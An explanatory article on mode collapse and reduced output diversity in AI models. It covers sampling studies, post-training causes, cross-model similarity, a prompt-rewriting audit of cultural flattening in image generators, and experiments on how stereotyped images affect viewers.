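*T* is the temperature, a setting that developers can change. At a temperature of 1, a gap of about 0.85 between two scores gives a 70/30 split. A gap of 14.75 gives odds of about 2.5 million to one, so the draw is still random but the result is practically always the same. Raising the temperature narrows the gap, but at 2, the maximum OpenAI's interface allows, the odds are still about 1,600 to one.

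### The same letter 200 times

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent. They ran the request 200 times, and GPT-4o answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The instruction affected which letter GPT-4o chose but did not produce the requested mix. It even made the result more lopsided, since the gap between the scores for A and B was 6.5 without the instruction and 14.75 with it.

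GPT-4o could describe the split correctly. Asked in a single call for the probabilities, it gave 70 and 30 per cent, and asked for a list of 20 answers, it produced roughly the right mix. To compare the two abilities, Jang and colleagues used the total variation distance between the answers *P* and the target *Q*:

$$TV(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Always answering A when the target is 70/30 gives a distance of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Over five targets of this kind, GPT-4o's separate answers averaged 0.52 from the target, while its descriptions averaged 0.03.

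Telling GPT-4o to follow a random procedure didn't help. In one version, it had to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and use that number to pick the letter, with everything up to 0.7 meaning A. The numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. With 42 ruled out, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

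A list is probably easier because the model can use its earlier answers when writing the next one, whereas separate calls share no memory. The lists came out in almost the same order each time, so GPT-4o was apparently choosing answers to fit the right proportions rather than making 20 random draws. The collapse returned when the researchers asked for a "list" of one.

Some newer models do better. GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer 77 per cent of the time on the 70/30 task, and its most common number from 1 to 100 came up in only 11 per cent of calls. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same letter every time and returned 47 in all 200 calls. Both models could describe the targets almost perfectly. Models newer than these were available by late 2026, so the size of the problem in current products is uncertain.

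### One opinion per kind of person

The same failure seen with letters and numbers also affects how models portray groups of people. Some researchers estimate public opinion by using language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a short description of an invented person, ask it a survey question, and repeat this for many such people.

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They described 100 invented people to it by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled its answers to each question. The pooled answers were an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. Asking GPT-4o once per question for the distribution of American opinion, without the invented people, reduced that distance to 0.22.

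They also repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each. In 57 of the combinations, the answer never changed. This is flattening, because everyone who fits the description gets the same opinion. Real people who share those six characteristics would surely disagree about some of the questions.

Choosing invented people who matched the actual respondents to each question didn't help (the distance was 0.48), so the wrong mix of people was not the main problem. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls lowered the distance to 0.36. The differences between invented Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those Pew had found, so some of the added variety reflected real differences between groups rather than noise.

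A distance of 0.22 is still large, since more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to match Pew's. The surveys also cover a country that English-language text describes at length. Jang and colleagues warn that descriptions may be worse for populations that the training data covers poorly, and nobody can check those descriptions without survey results.

### Where in training the variety goes

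GPT-4o's developer has not released its base model, so Jang and colleagues used open models to look for the cause. OLMo-2 was the most informative because its developers published a copy after every stage of post-training. The distances below are averages over five targets.

| OLMo-2 after | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Predicting text only (the base model) | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on sample answers | 0.321 |
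| Direct preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these targets. The tuned version of Qwen2.5, another open model, also scored 0.54, while its base model scored 0.203. A version of Qwen2.5 with further training on text and code, but no instruction training, scored 0.168, so more training doesn't necessarily narrow the answers.

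Base models need a different style of prompt from tuned ones, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore kept the prompt the same and added the difference between the tuned and base models' parameters to the base model in steps. The more they added, the further the answers moved from the target. At 125 per cent of the difference, the collapse was worse than in the released model.

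The evidence against post-training is good, but it doesn't identify a single stage as the cause. Each stage of OLMo-2 builds on the one before, so the table can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation. The base models weren't reliable either, and all of them missed the two uneven five-way targets by a wide margin. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 was an exception, matching the 70/30 target better than its base model did.

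One reason to expect collapse is that post-training often rewards a single good answer. Suppose 70 per cent of people want answer A and 30 per cent want B, and a model scores a point whenever its answer suits the person asking. Always answering A scores a point 70 per cent of the time. Answering A and B in the right proportions scores a point only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so training for the highest score removes B. Training a model to predict text has the opposite effect, because the model does best by giving each answer a probability that matches how often it appears. Jang and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding groups of answers instead of single ones, though they did not test this.

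### Raters who prefer familiar text

The people who rate answers may add to the problem. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. The proposal draws on psychological research that found people like things more after repeated exposure and find statements more believable when they are easy to process.

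To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability, which the researchers used as a measure of familiarity. This is decent evidence for the bias, but the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be better in other ways, such as clarity, and preferring it for that reason wouldn't be a bias.

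*Verbalized Sampling* works out what such a preference would do in training. Write π_ref(*y*|*x*) for the base model's probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reward is then

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the preference for familiar text, and ε is noise. Estimates of α from the HelpSteer data were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure familiarity.

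Training on human preferences usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by *e*^(r/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. Substituting the reward above gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

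The last factor is the same for equally useful answers, so it cancels out and leaves the base model's probability raised to the power γ. The exponent γ is greater than 1 whenever raters favour familiar text.

Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which add up to 0.244. Dividing each cube by that total gives new probabilities of about 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4 per cent.

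| γ | Most common answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Third answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 78.3 | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |

A γ of 3 means that α is twice β. With an α of 0.57, β would be about 0.29, and a weaker penalty would sharpen the probabilities further. Under this formula, a mild but consistent preference for the more common answers is enough to reduce an answer's share from one in ten to one in 250, even if raters don't dislike the rarer answers.

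Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2's answers had already narrowed during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. The tuned version of Mistral 7B also collapsed to a narrow range of answers, although its developer describes a process without human-preference training. Sample answers can also lead a model to favour particular content. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

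Fine-tuning does not always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers can be more varied than the target as well as less varied, and that training on sample answers can correct either error.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers, say five, with a probability for each. In their example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same pun about getting mugged, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produced five different ones. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, by an automatic measure.

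Asking for probabilities may add little variety beyond asking for a list. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, those requested as a list scored 2.93, and those requested as a list with probabilities scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

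Forbidding a model's most common answer is less effective, as GPT-4o's move from 42 to 37 suggests. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same with names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. When given lists of banned names, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half. Combining verbalized sampling with a running count of the names already used worked much better, cutting the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent.

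All these methods require somebody to realise there should be more than one answer. A person who asks for a picture of a wedding usually wants one picture and has no reason to ask for a distribution.

### How alike are different models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to another company's model often doesn't produce a different answer. They collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, and had numerous models answer a selection of them repeatedly. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means a program encodes two texts identically. Different models also gave similar answers. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from eight models on average.

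The study won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025 (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). In its best-known example, the study reports that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time gave answers that formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 of the original study's own answers, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates the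 general pattern.

This corrects the description more than it weakens the finding, since answers that use one metaphor 80 or 90 per cent of the time are arguably more uniform than answers split between two clusters. Many of the rarer metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several options. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1 per cent. In their revised version of October 2026, Jiang and colleagues call the weaver cluster secondary, but weaving wasn't the second most common idea in the answers that Schaeffer's team re-examined.

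The objection to the baseline is more serious. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one request would be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as a river in one and a thief in the other, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

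| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 (%) | Similarity above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as the original study reported | 81 | 61.2 |
| Different ideas, according to a language model's labels | 54 | 20 |
| Different ideas, according to automatic clustering | 61 | 32 |

Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. On this fairer comparison, pairs in the original study still exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The excess could be somewhat larger, because all the answers come from models, and a shared writing style may raise the similarity of even different ideas.

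The remaining dispute is about remedies. The original study tested min-p, a different way of drawing words that its inventors designed to increase variety. The answers stayed similar, and the study concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the inventors' own data give no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence that other methods would fail.

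They then tested five reworded prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five generally raised the measured diversity. With the most effective wordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Rewording changes the output, but some of that change may be in the phrasing rather than the ideas. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* lists prompting among the proposed remedies.

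Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of human writers might also choose that comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but excluded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Little variety, a dominant culture, and harm

The claims that the answers are all alike, that they impose one culture, and that this harms everyone else each need separate evidence.

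There is strong evidence that a single model's outputs vary little when it answers the same request repeatedly, because the 70/30 test has a known target and the survey test has real human answers to compare with. The evidence that different models converge is weaker. They share favourite ideas more than the fairer baseline predicts, but nobody has shown that they do so more than people would. The models in the reanalysis date mostly from 2025 and 2026 and had an average similarity of 0.805, so the pattern has outlasted at least one generation of models.

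The evidence that the favoured output reflects a dominant culture is much weaker in this research. Jiang and colleagues call the river a "Western-centric" metaphor, but they did not test that, and all their requests were in English. The label is doubtful because a famous passage in the *Analects* of Confucius also compares the passing of things to a river. Other favourites don't obviously belong to any dominant culture, such as the number 42 or the name Elara, which models use in fiction far more often than human writers do.

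The formula for typicality bias helps to explain why. Among equally good answers, it makes the base model's most likely answer more common but never changes which answer is most likely. If white gowns are the most likely wedding dress in the training text, sharpening will make them nearly universal, and it would do the same for red saris if the text favoured those. To show that a dominant culture benefits, researchers therefore need to check which answer is most likely, as Seo and colleagues did when they found that unprompted wedding pictures were closest to American ones. Those pictures came from image models, which work differently from the language models in these tests, although a language model that collapses during prompt revision could also make pictures less varied.

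Repetition doesn't necessarily harm anyone. A chatbot that always tells the same coffee joke is dull, but it doesn't lower anybody's standing. The children's stories with almost no female animals are a problem because of who is missing, and would still be one if every plot were different. However, repetition makes an existing slant worse, because a group with a 10 per cent share of the model's probabilities can vanish from its answers.

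Some evidence suggests that such repetition reaches human writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. This doesn't show that any group lost standing as a result. Jiang and colleagues warn that models may suppress other worldviews, but this is a prediction, and testing it would require studying the people who read the models' answers.

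## Auditing a deployed system: measuring flattening, tracing its source and testing its effects

If a commercial image generator draws snow behind every Finnish lawyer, the snow could come from the image model itself or from prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's request. A developer who retrains the wrong model may see little improvement, so an auditor needs more than the pictures to trace the source.

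Urman and colleagues collected both the rewritten prompts and the pictures. Other auditors can copy most of their procedure, but some of the scores need careful interpretation.

### Prompts, places and systems

They began with 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 areas of life, including housing, religion, politics and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds worked on the wording to avoid assuming a Western setting.

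As a baseline, the team gave the systems each prompt once in English without naming a country. They then translated it into a local language and added the place, so the Italian version read, in translation, "a living room in Italy". Native speakers checked the translations. The 15 languages and their places made 31 pairings (Finland was paired with both Finnish and Swedish), for a total of 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts.

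The team tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. All three returned the rewritten prompt to developers through the companies' programming interfaces, but people using the websites don't see it. xAI's image generator also rewrites prompts, but the company stopped returning the new text around March 2026, before the team could test it. Audits like this are possible only while companies disclose the rewritten prompts.

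Even after repeated attempts, DALL-E 3 refused 72 per cent of the political prompts about mainland China and 50 per cent of those about Russia, but under 17 per cent of those about English-speaking places. The scores cover only prompts that produced a picture, so an auditor should report refusals separately.

### Scoring markedness and flattening

The first score uses an idea from linguistics. A "marked" form is one that people label because it departs from the default, as in "Hindu wedding" beside plain "wedding". To measure this, Urman and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. If *e*(*p*, *m*, *c*) is the list for system *m*'s rewriting of prompt *p* in context *c*, and ∅ means that the prompt named no place, the contextual markedness score is

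$$\text{CMS}(p,m,c)=1-\cos\bigl(e(p,m,\varnothing),\,e(p,m,c)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a score of 0 means naming the place made no measurable difference. A cosine of 0.75 gives a score of 0.25. The researchers averaged the scores over all the prompts for each context.

The score shows which places a system treats as close to its default. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Egypt ought to look different from one in Ohio. The team analysed one rewriting per prompt, so part of every score is ordinary variation between runs that has nothing to do with culture. An auditor could measure that variation by having the system rewrite each baseline prompt twice and comparing the two versions.

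The second score, for cultural flattening, shows whether a system adds the same few words whatever the prompt is about. The researchers listed the words that each rewriting had added, leaving out place names and words such as "the". They scored these words by TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high when a word appears often for one context and rarely for the others. Two shares follow from it:

$$\text{Prev}(m,c)=\frac{\text{distinctive words added for } c}{\text{all different words added for } c}$$

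$$\text{Spread}(m,c)=\frac{\text{prompts that gained at least one of the ten most distinctive words}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

A word counts as distinctive in the first formula, for prevalence, if its score is in the top quarter for that system. The cultural flattening score is the mean of the two shares:

$$\text{CFS}(m,c)=\frac{\text{Prev}(m,c)+\text{Spread}(m,c)}{2}$$

Suppose 18 per cent of the words a system adds for Switzerland are distinctive, and at least one of the top ten appears in 250 of the 280 prompts. The spread is 250/280, or about 0.89, and the flattening score is (0.18 + 0.89)/2, or about 0.54.

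Most of that score comes from the spread. Urman and colleagues state that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but the ordinary mean they use doesn't penalise an imbalance between the two, which was their reason for choosing it. A context with 0.54 on both measures would score about the same as this one. The geometric mean, √(0.18 × 0.89), would lower this score to 0.40 and leave the balanced context at 0.54. An auditor should therefore report both shares as well as the combined score. In this case the spread is arguably the better evidence, since a rewriter that puts snow and chalets into prompts about advertising is flattening Switzerland even if the rest of its vocabulary is varied.

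### What the systems added

The United States was closest to the default in all three systems, with markedness scores from 0.21 to 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, in Finnish, had the highest score, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts scored nearly as high.

Language could explain some of this, because the baseline, American and British prompts were all in English. But it can't explain the whole order. The prompts for Germany were in German, yet Germany ranked third, ahead of Australia and India, which the team also tested in English.

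The contexts ranked differently on flattening, with the Swiss and Nordic ones scoring highest. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. In these contexts, only 15 to 22 per cent of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

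These are some of the most distinctive words that DALL-E 3 added:

| Context | Words |
|---|---|
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, fondue |
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, pine, forest |
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, papyrus |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, tacos, desert |
| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket |

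When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL-E 3 described a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background. For an opposition politician in Australia, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. Urman and colleagues say the vocabulary it used for Egypt reduces a contemporary country to pharaonic imagery.

The word lists are weaker evidence than the scores. TF-IDF will produce a list of distinctive words for any place, including the United States, and the researchers themselves judged which lists were stereotypical. Some of the Arabic-speaking contexts had only moderate flattening scores, so their distinctive words appeared in fewer prompts than the Swiss ones, which appeared in nearly every prompt. But the ranking of places stayed broadly similar when the cut-off for distinctive words or the number of top words changed, and the three systems agreed moderately well with one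 another.

### Testing whether the rewriting changes the picture

When a rewritten prompt mentions snow and the picture is snowy, the image model might have drawn snow without the rewriting. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and the versions revised by GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter to two open image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. They kept every other setting the same. A vision-language model then described each picture in text, and the team compared the descriptions.

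The table shows how often some words appeared in the descriptions.

| Image model and place | Word | Original prompts (%) | Revised prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux, United Kingdom | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 39.8 |
| Flux, United Kingdom | rain | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Flux, Australia | desert | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Flux, United States | suburban | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Flux, India | kurta | 7.8 | 16.7 |
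| SDXL, United Kingdom | decker (as in double-decker) | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| SDXL, India | doorway | 19.7 | 5.9 |

The rewriting made 13 to 15 words significantly more common in each model's pictures and only one or two less common. Markedness rose significantly for all four places with Flux and for three of the four with SDXL. Average flattening rose from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux and from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL. (Some individual scores in this test exceed 1, which a mean of two shares can't do, so the team seems to have added the shares without dividing by two. The percentage increases are unaffected, but nobody should compare these scores with the earlier ones.)

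India was the exception in SDXL, where its markedness hardly changed. The image models already drew bindis and dhotis without any rewriting, and the rewriter added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. A developer who removed the rewriter would get rid of its additions, but the bindis and dhotis would remain.

This is good evidence that the rewritten text causes some of the stereotyped imagery. The same image model generated both pictures in each pair, so its own biases can't explain the difference between them. But the evidence comes from SDXL and Flux, and the image model inside GPT-Image-1.5 may follow its prompts more or less closely. The comparison also tests the rewriting as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the cultural words matter or merely the extra detail. An auditor could test this by deleting the cultural words from the revised prompts and generating the pictures again.

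The main test covers only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with prompts in English. This separates the effect of rewriting from that of language, but it leaves out the most flattened places. Urman and colleagues therefore added a case study of Switzerland with three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian, an English version ending "in Switzerland", and a rewritten version of that English prompt.

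The second and third versions differ only in the rewriting, which introduced words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen". Rewriting alone gave a median distance from the plain baseline of 0.78 with SDXL and 0.69 with Flux. Language and rewriting together gave 0.85 to 0.89 with SDXL and 0.71 to 0.75 with Flux. The rewriting therefore matters in at least one place outside the English-speaking world, but no test isolates its effect for Finland or Egypt.

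In the commercial systems, an average of between 33 and 46 per cent of the words that were distinctive in descriptions of the pictures were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts. Some of these words would probably have appeared without the rewriting. The other distinctive words must have come from elsewhere, such as the image model or the program that described its pictures. Fixing the rewriter would help, but much of the distinctive imagery would remain.

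### Where audits go wrong

A careful audit can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 academic papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. Of these measures, 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output and 25.4 per cent how people interact with the output (some fall into more than one group). Many have little connection to where people experience harm, and few come with a threshold at which a developer should change or withdraw the system.

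The flattening score also has no established threshold for how much flattening is too much. A score of 0.54 is high compared with other countries' scores in the same audit, but that doesn't show whether it is acceptable. A developer can use the score to compare two versions of a rewriter, but it would be hard to justify as a pass mark.

A similarity score with no suitable comparison can mislead too. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) studied 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew of "a woman from Venezuela". A Venezuelan woman complained that the faces all looked alike, and the researchers took the pictures' average similarities to one another, from 0.62 to 0.79, as confirmation. But the 50 pictures of "a person", with no country specified, scored from 0.67 to 0.83, so by this measure the pictures of Venezuelan women were slightly more varied.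 The complaint may still be right, because a program that compares whole pictures can easily miss a facial feature they share, such as the same nose.

The same study shows that an automatic score can differ widely from people's judgements. The researchers asked 133 online participants to choose 20 of the 50 pictures of "a person" and arrange them by how well they matched what they had expected. One picture ranked third for similarity to the rest of the set, so it was highly typical of the model's output, but 39 participants put it in the lowest position. The picture that participants most often placed in the top two rows ranked only 40th for similarity. An auditor who used typicality to estimate what users expect would have misjudged both pictures.

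Using a model to measure flattening can bias the results. Urman and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe tens of thousands of images. If it recognises a Union Jack more readily than a Romanian embroidery pattern, British flattening will look worse than Romanian flattening. Comparing original with revised prompts reduces this problem, because the same model describes both sets of images, but the bias can still affect comparisons between countries. The team checked 150 descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details, although they call the check informal.

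Smaller errors are easy to miss in a long chain of software. One of the most distinctive words for Australia was "opus", apparently because the program that reduces words to their dictionary forms had turned "opera", from the Sydney Opera House, into its Latin singular. This did not harm the results, but reading the word lists is the only way to notice it.

Companies often don't use the tests researchers publish. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports interviews with 12 people whose work included measuring these harms in systems built on language models. Eleven described problems with validity, such as wrongly labelled examples or tests that define the same harm differently. Eleven also said public tests were not specific enough. A company can learn little about its customer-service chatbot from a general collection of sentences, and a label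 such as "hate speech" is of limited use if it doesn't record which group the sentence attacks.

Six of the 12 interviewees were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because a model may have trained on the questions, in which case a good score shows that it has memorised the test. Some used public benchmarks only as inspiration for private ones, which avoids the problem but prevents outsiders from checking the results. Two saw less commercial reason to measure representational harms than to measure other harms, and some reported that colleagues didn't value measurements of harms that nobody knew how to fix.

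The sample is small, and non-disclosure agreements kept some people from taking part or answering fully. But the complaints fit the Swiss case well. An auditor of a travel company's image tool might accept mountains in most pictures of Switzerland, while a schoolbook publisher should probably object to mountains in a picture of a Swiss parliament.

### Do the pictures change what people think?

None of these scores measures whether anyone was affected. The best evidence of effects on people comes mostly from image search, which researchers have studied for longer than image generation.

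In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked Americans what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people eight pictures for each job, presented as search results, and asked again. They varied how many of the pictures showed women.

Participants made quite accurate first estimates and mostly kept to them. Kay and colleagues report that the pictures determined about 7 per cent of the later opinion, meaning that each additional percentage point of women in the pictures raised the later estimate by 0.07 points. Showing six women instead of two among the eight pictures, an increase of 50 percentage points, would raise the estimate by about 3.5 points. The effect is small, and the researchers measured it immediately after showing the pictures.

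The effect is much larger when people know nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for "person" from dozens of countries, in local languages. Countries with more gender inequality tended to get a higher share of pictures of men, up to about 90 per cent in Hungary and Turkey, compared with around half in Iceland and Finland.

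They then showed 130 Americans pictures of four obscure professions, including the peruker, who makes wigs, and the lapidary, who cuts gems. For each profession, participants saw either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each. Afterwards, 31 per cent of answers named a woman as the more likely member of the profession when participants had seen mostly men, against 58 per cent when they had seen equal numbers. Participants also chose between a male and a female job applicant, and were roughly 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing equal numbers.

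Most of this gap came from the balanced pictures. Participants had assumed from the start that these workers were men, and the male-dominated pictures barely changed that. In another experiment, with 137 people, pictures with 90 per cent men shifted participants' assumptions towards men, and pictures with 70 per cent women shifted them towards women. So the pictures can move beliefs in both directions, but the hiring decisions were imaginary and peruker is an unusual job. For a familiar job such as nursing, the smaller effect Kay and colleagues found is probably the better guide.

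*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures with text in a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom completed the task. Some participants searched Google Images for pictures of 22 occupations, while others searched Google News for written descriptions of them. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

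The pictures that participants chose were far more gendered than the texts, which often mentioned no gender. People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures. Most people who work as models may well be women, so a stronger rating isn't necessarily less accurate. These results are therefore better evidence that the pictures influenced people's ratings than that they made the ratings less accurate.

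Participants also took a test of how quickly they associate men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger association than the control group, and three days later it was the only group that still did. But its difference from the text group was not statistically significant, and researchers dispute how reliable such tests are. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive.

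### Experiments with generative AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. One hundred participants looked at six faces at a time (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task.

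Participants chose the white man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In another group, which saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, a small to medium effect by the usual standard (*d* = 0.46). The increase was clear relative to most of the other faces but fell just short of significance relative to Asian men.

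This is the most direct evidence that a real image generator's stereotypes can influence its viewers. But participants knew they were looking at AI pictures of financial managers and then answered a question about financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

A 2025 study, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, took more control by simulating the AI. Participants chose character traits for unfamiliar faces while a simulated assistant recommended traits that fitted gender stereotypes, were neutral or went against them. Across four experiments, the recommendations could amplify or reverse participants' stereotyping. The reversal matters for designers because it suggests that recommendations can do more than increase prejudice. The experiments don't show how often real products make recommendations that fit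 stereotypes or go against them.

### What users notice

Beliefs can change without anyone noticing, but people can easily report being angry at a picture. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries and showed each one pictures of people who shared their nationality or gender. An Egyptian woman said that the model "thinks of Egypt only in Pharaoh terms". Urman and colleagues found something similar in the rewritten prompts, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images directly from the user's words. Pharaohs can therefore appear without prompt revision, which is another reason not to blame it for all of them.

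The Venezuelan woman was the angriest, and was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. Stable Diffusion's filter had blacked out eight of the 50 pictures of women from her country as too sexual, and several of the rest were still sexualised. Non-binary participants complained that the model portrayed them as altered women, or "women-lite", as one put it.

An Indian man from a city took a milder view. He accepted that most of the pictures would show rural people, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had hoped for one or two like himself. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh was also disappointed to find nobody who looked like her among 50 pictures.

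Her disappointment is understandable, but 50 pictures are too few to show that a model leaves out a very small group. If a group should appear in a share *s* of the pictures, the chance that it is missing from *n* independent pictures is

$$(1-s)^n$$

Even if a model represents groups in proportion, a group with a 1 per cent share has about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 pictures. An auditor would need 299 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one member. If city-dwellers had a share of, say, 30 per cent, their absence from 50 pictures would be overwhelming evidence that the model was under-representing them.

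Interviews like these can reveal harms that an auditor had not thought to measure. The study included only one or two people from each country, so it can't show how common their reactions are, and the researchers rightly avoid treating them as spokespeople.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring harm. Kay and colleagues found that people rated search results more highly when the pictures matched the gender stereotype of the job. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, a preregistered 2026 survey of a representative American sample, found that people preferred AI pictures to match the actual proportions of men and women. A company that tuned its product for approval might therefore keep the pattern that shifts people's beliefs, and the majority's approval would hide the reaction of the woman from Venezuela.

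### Effects that nobody has measured

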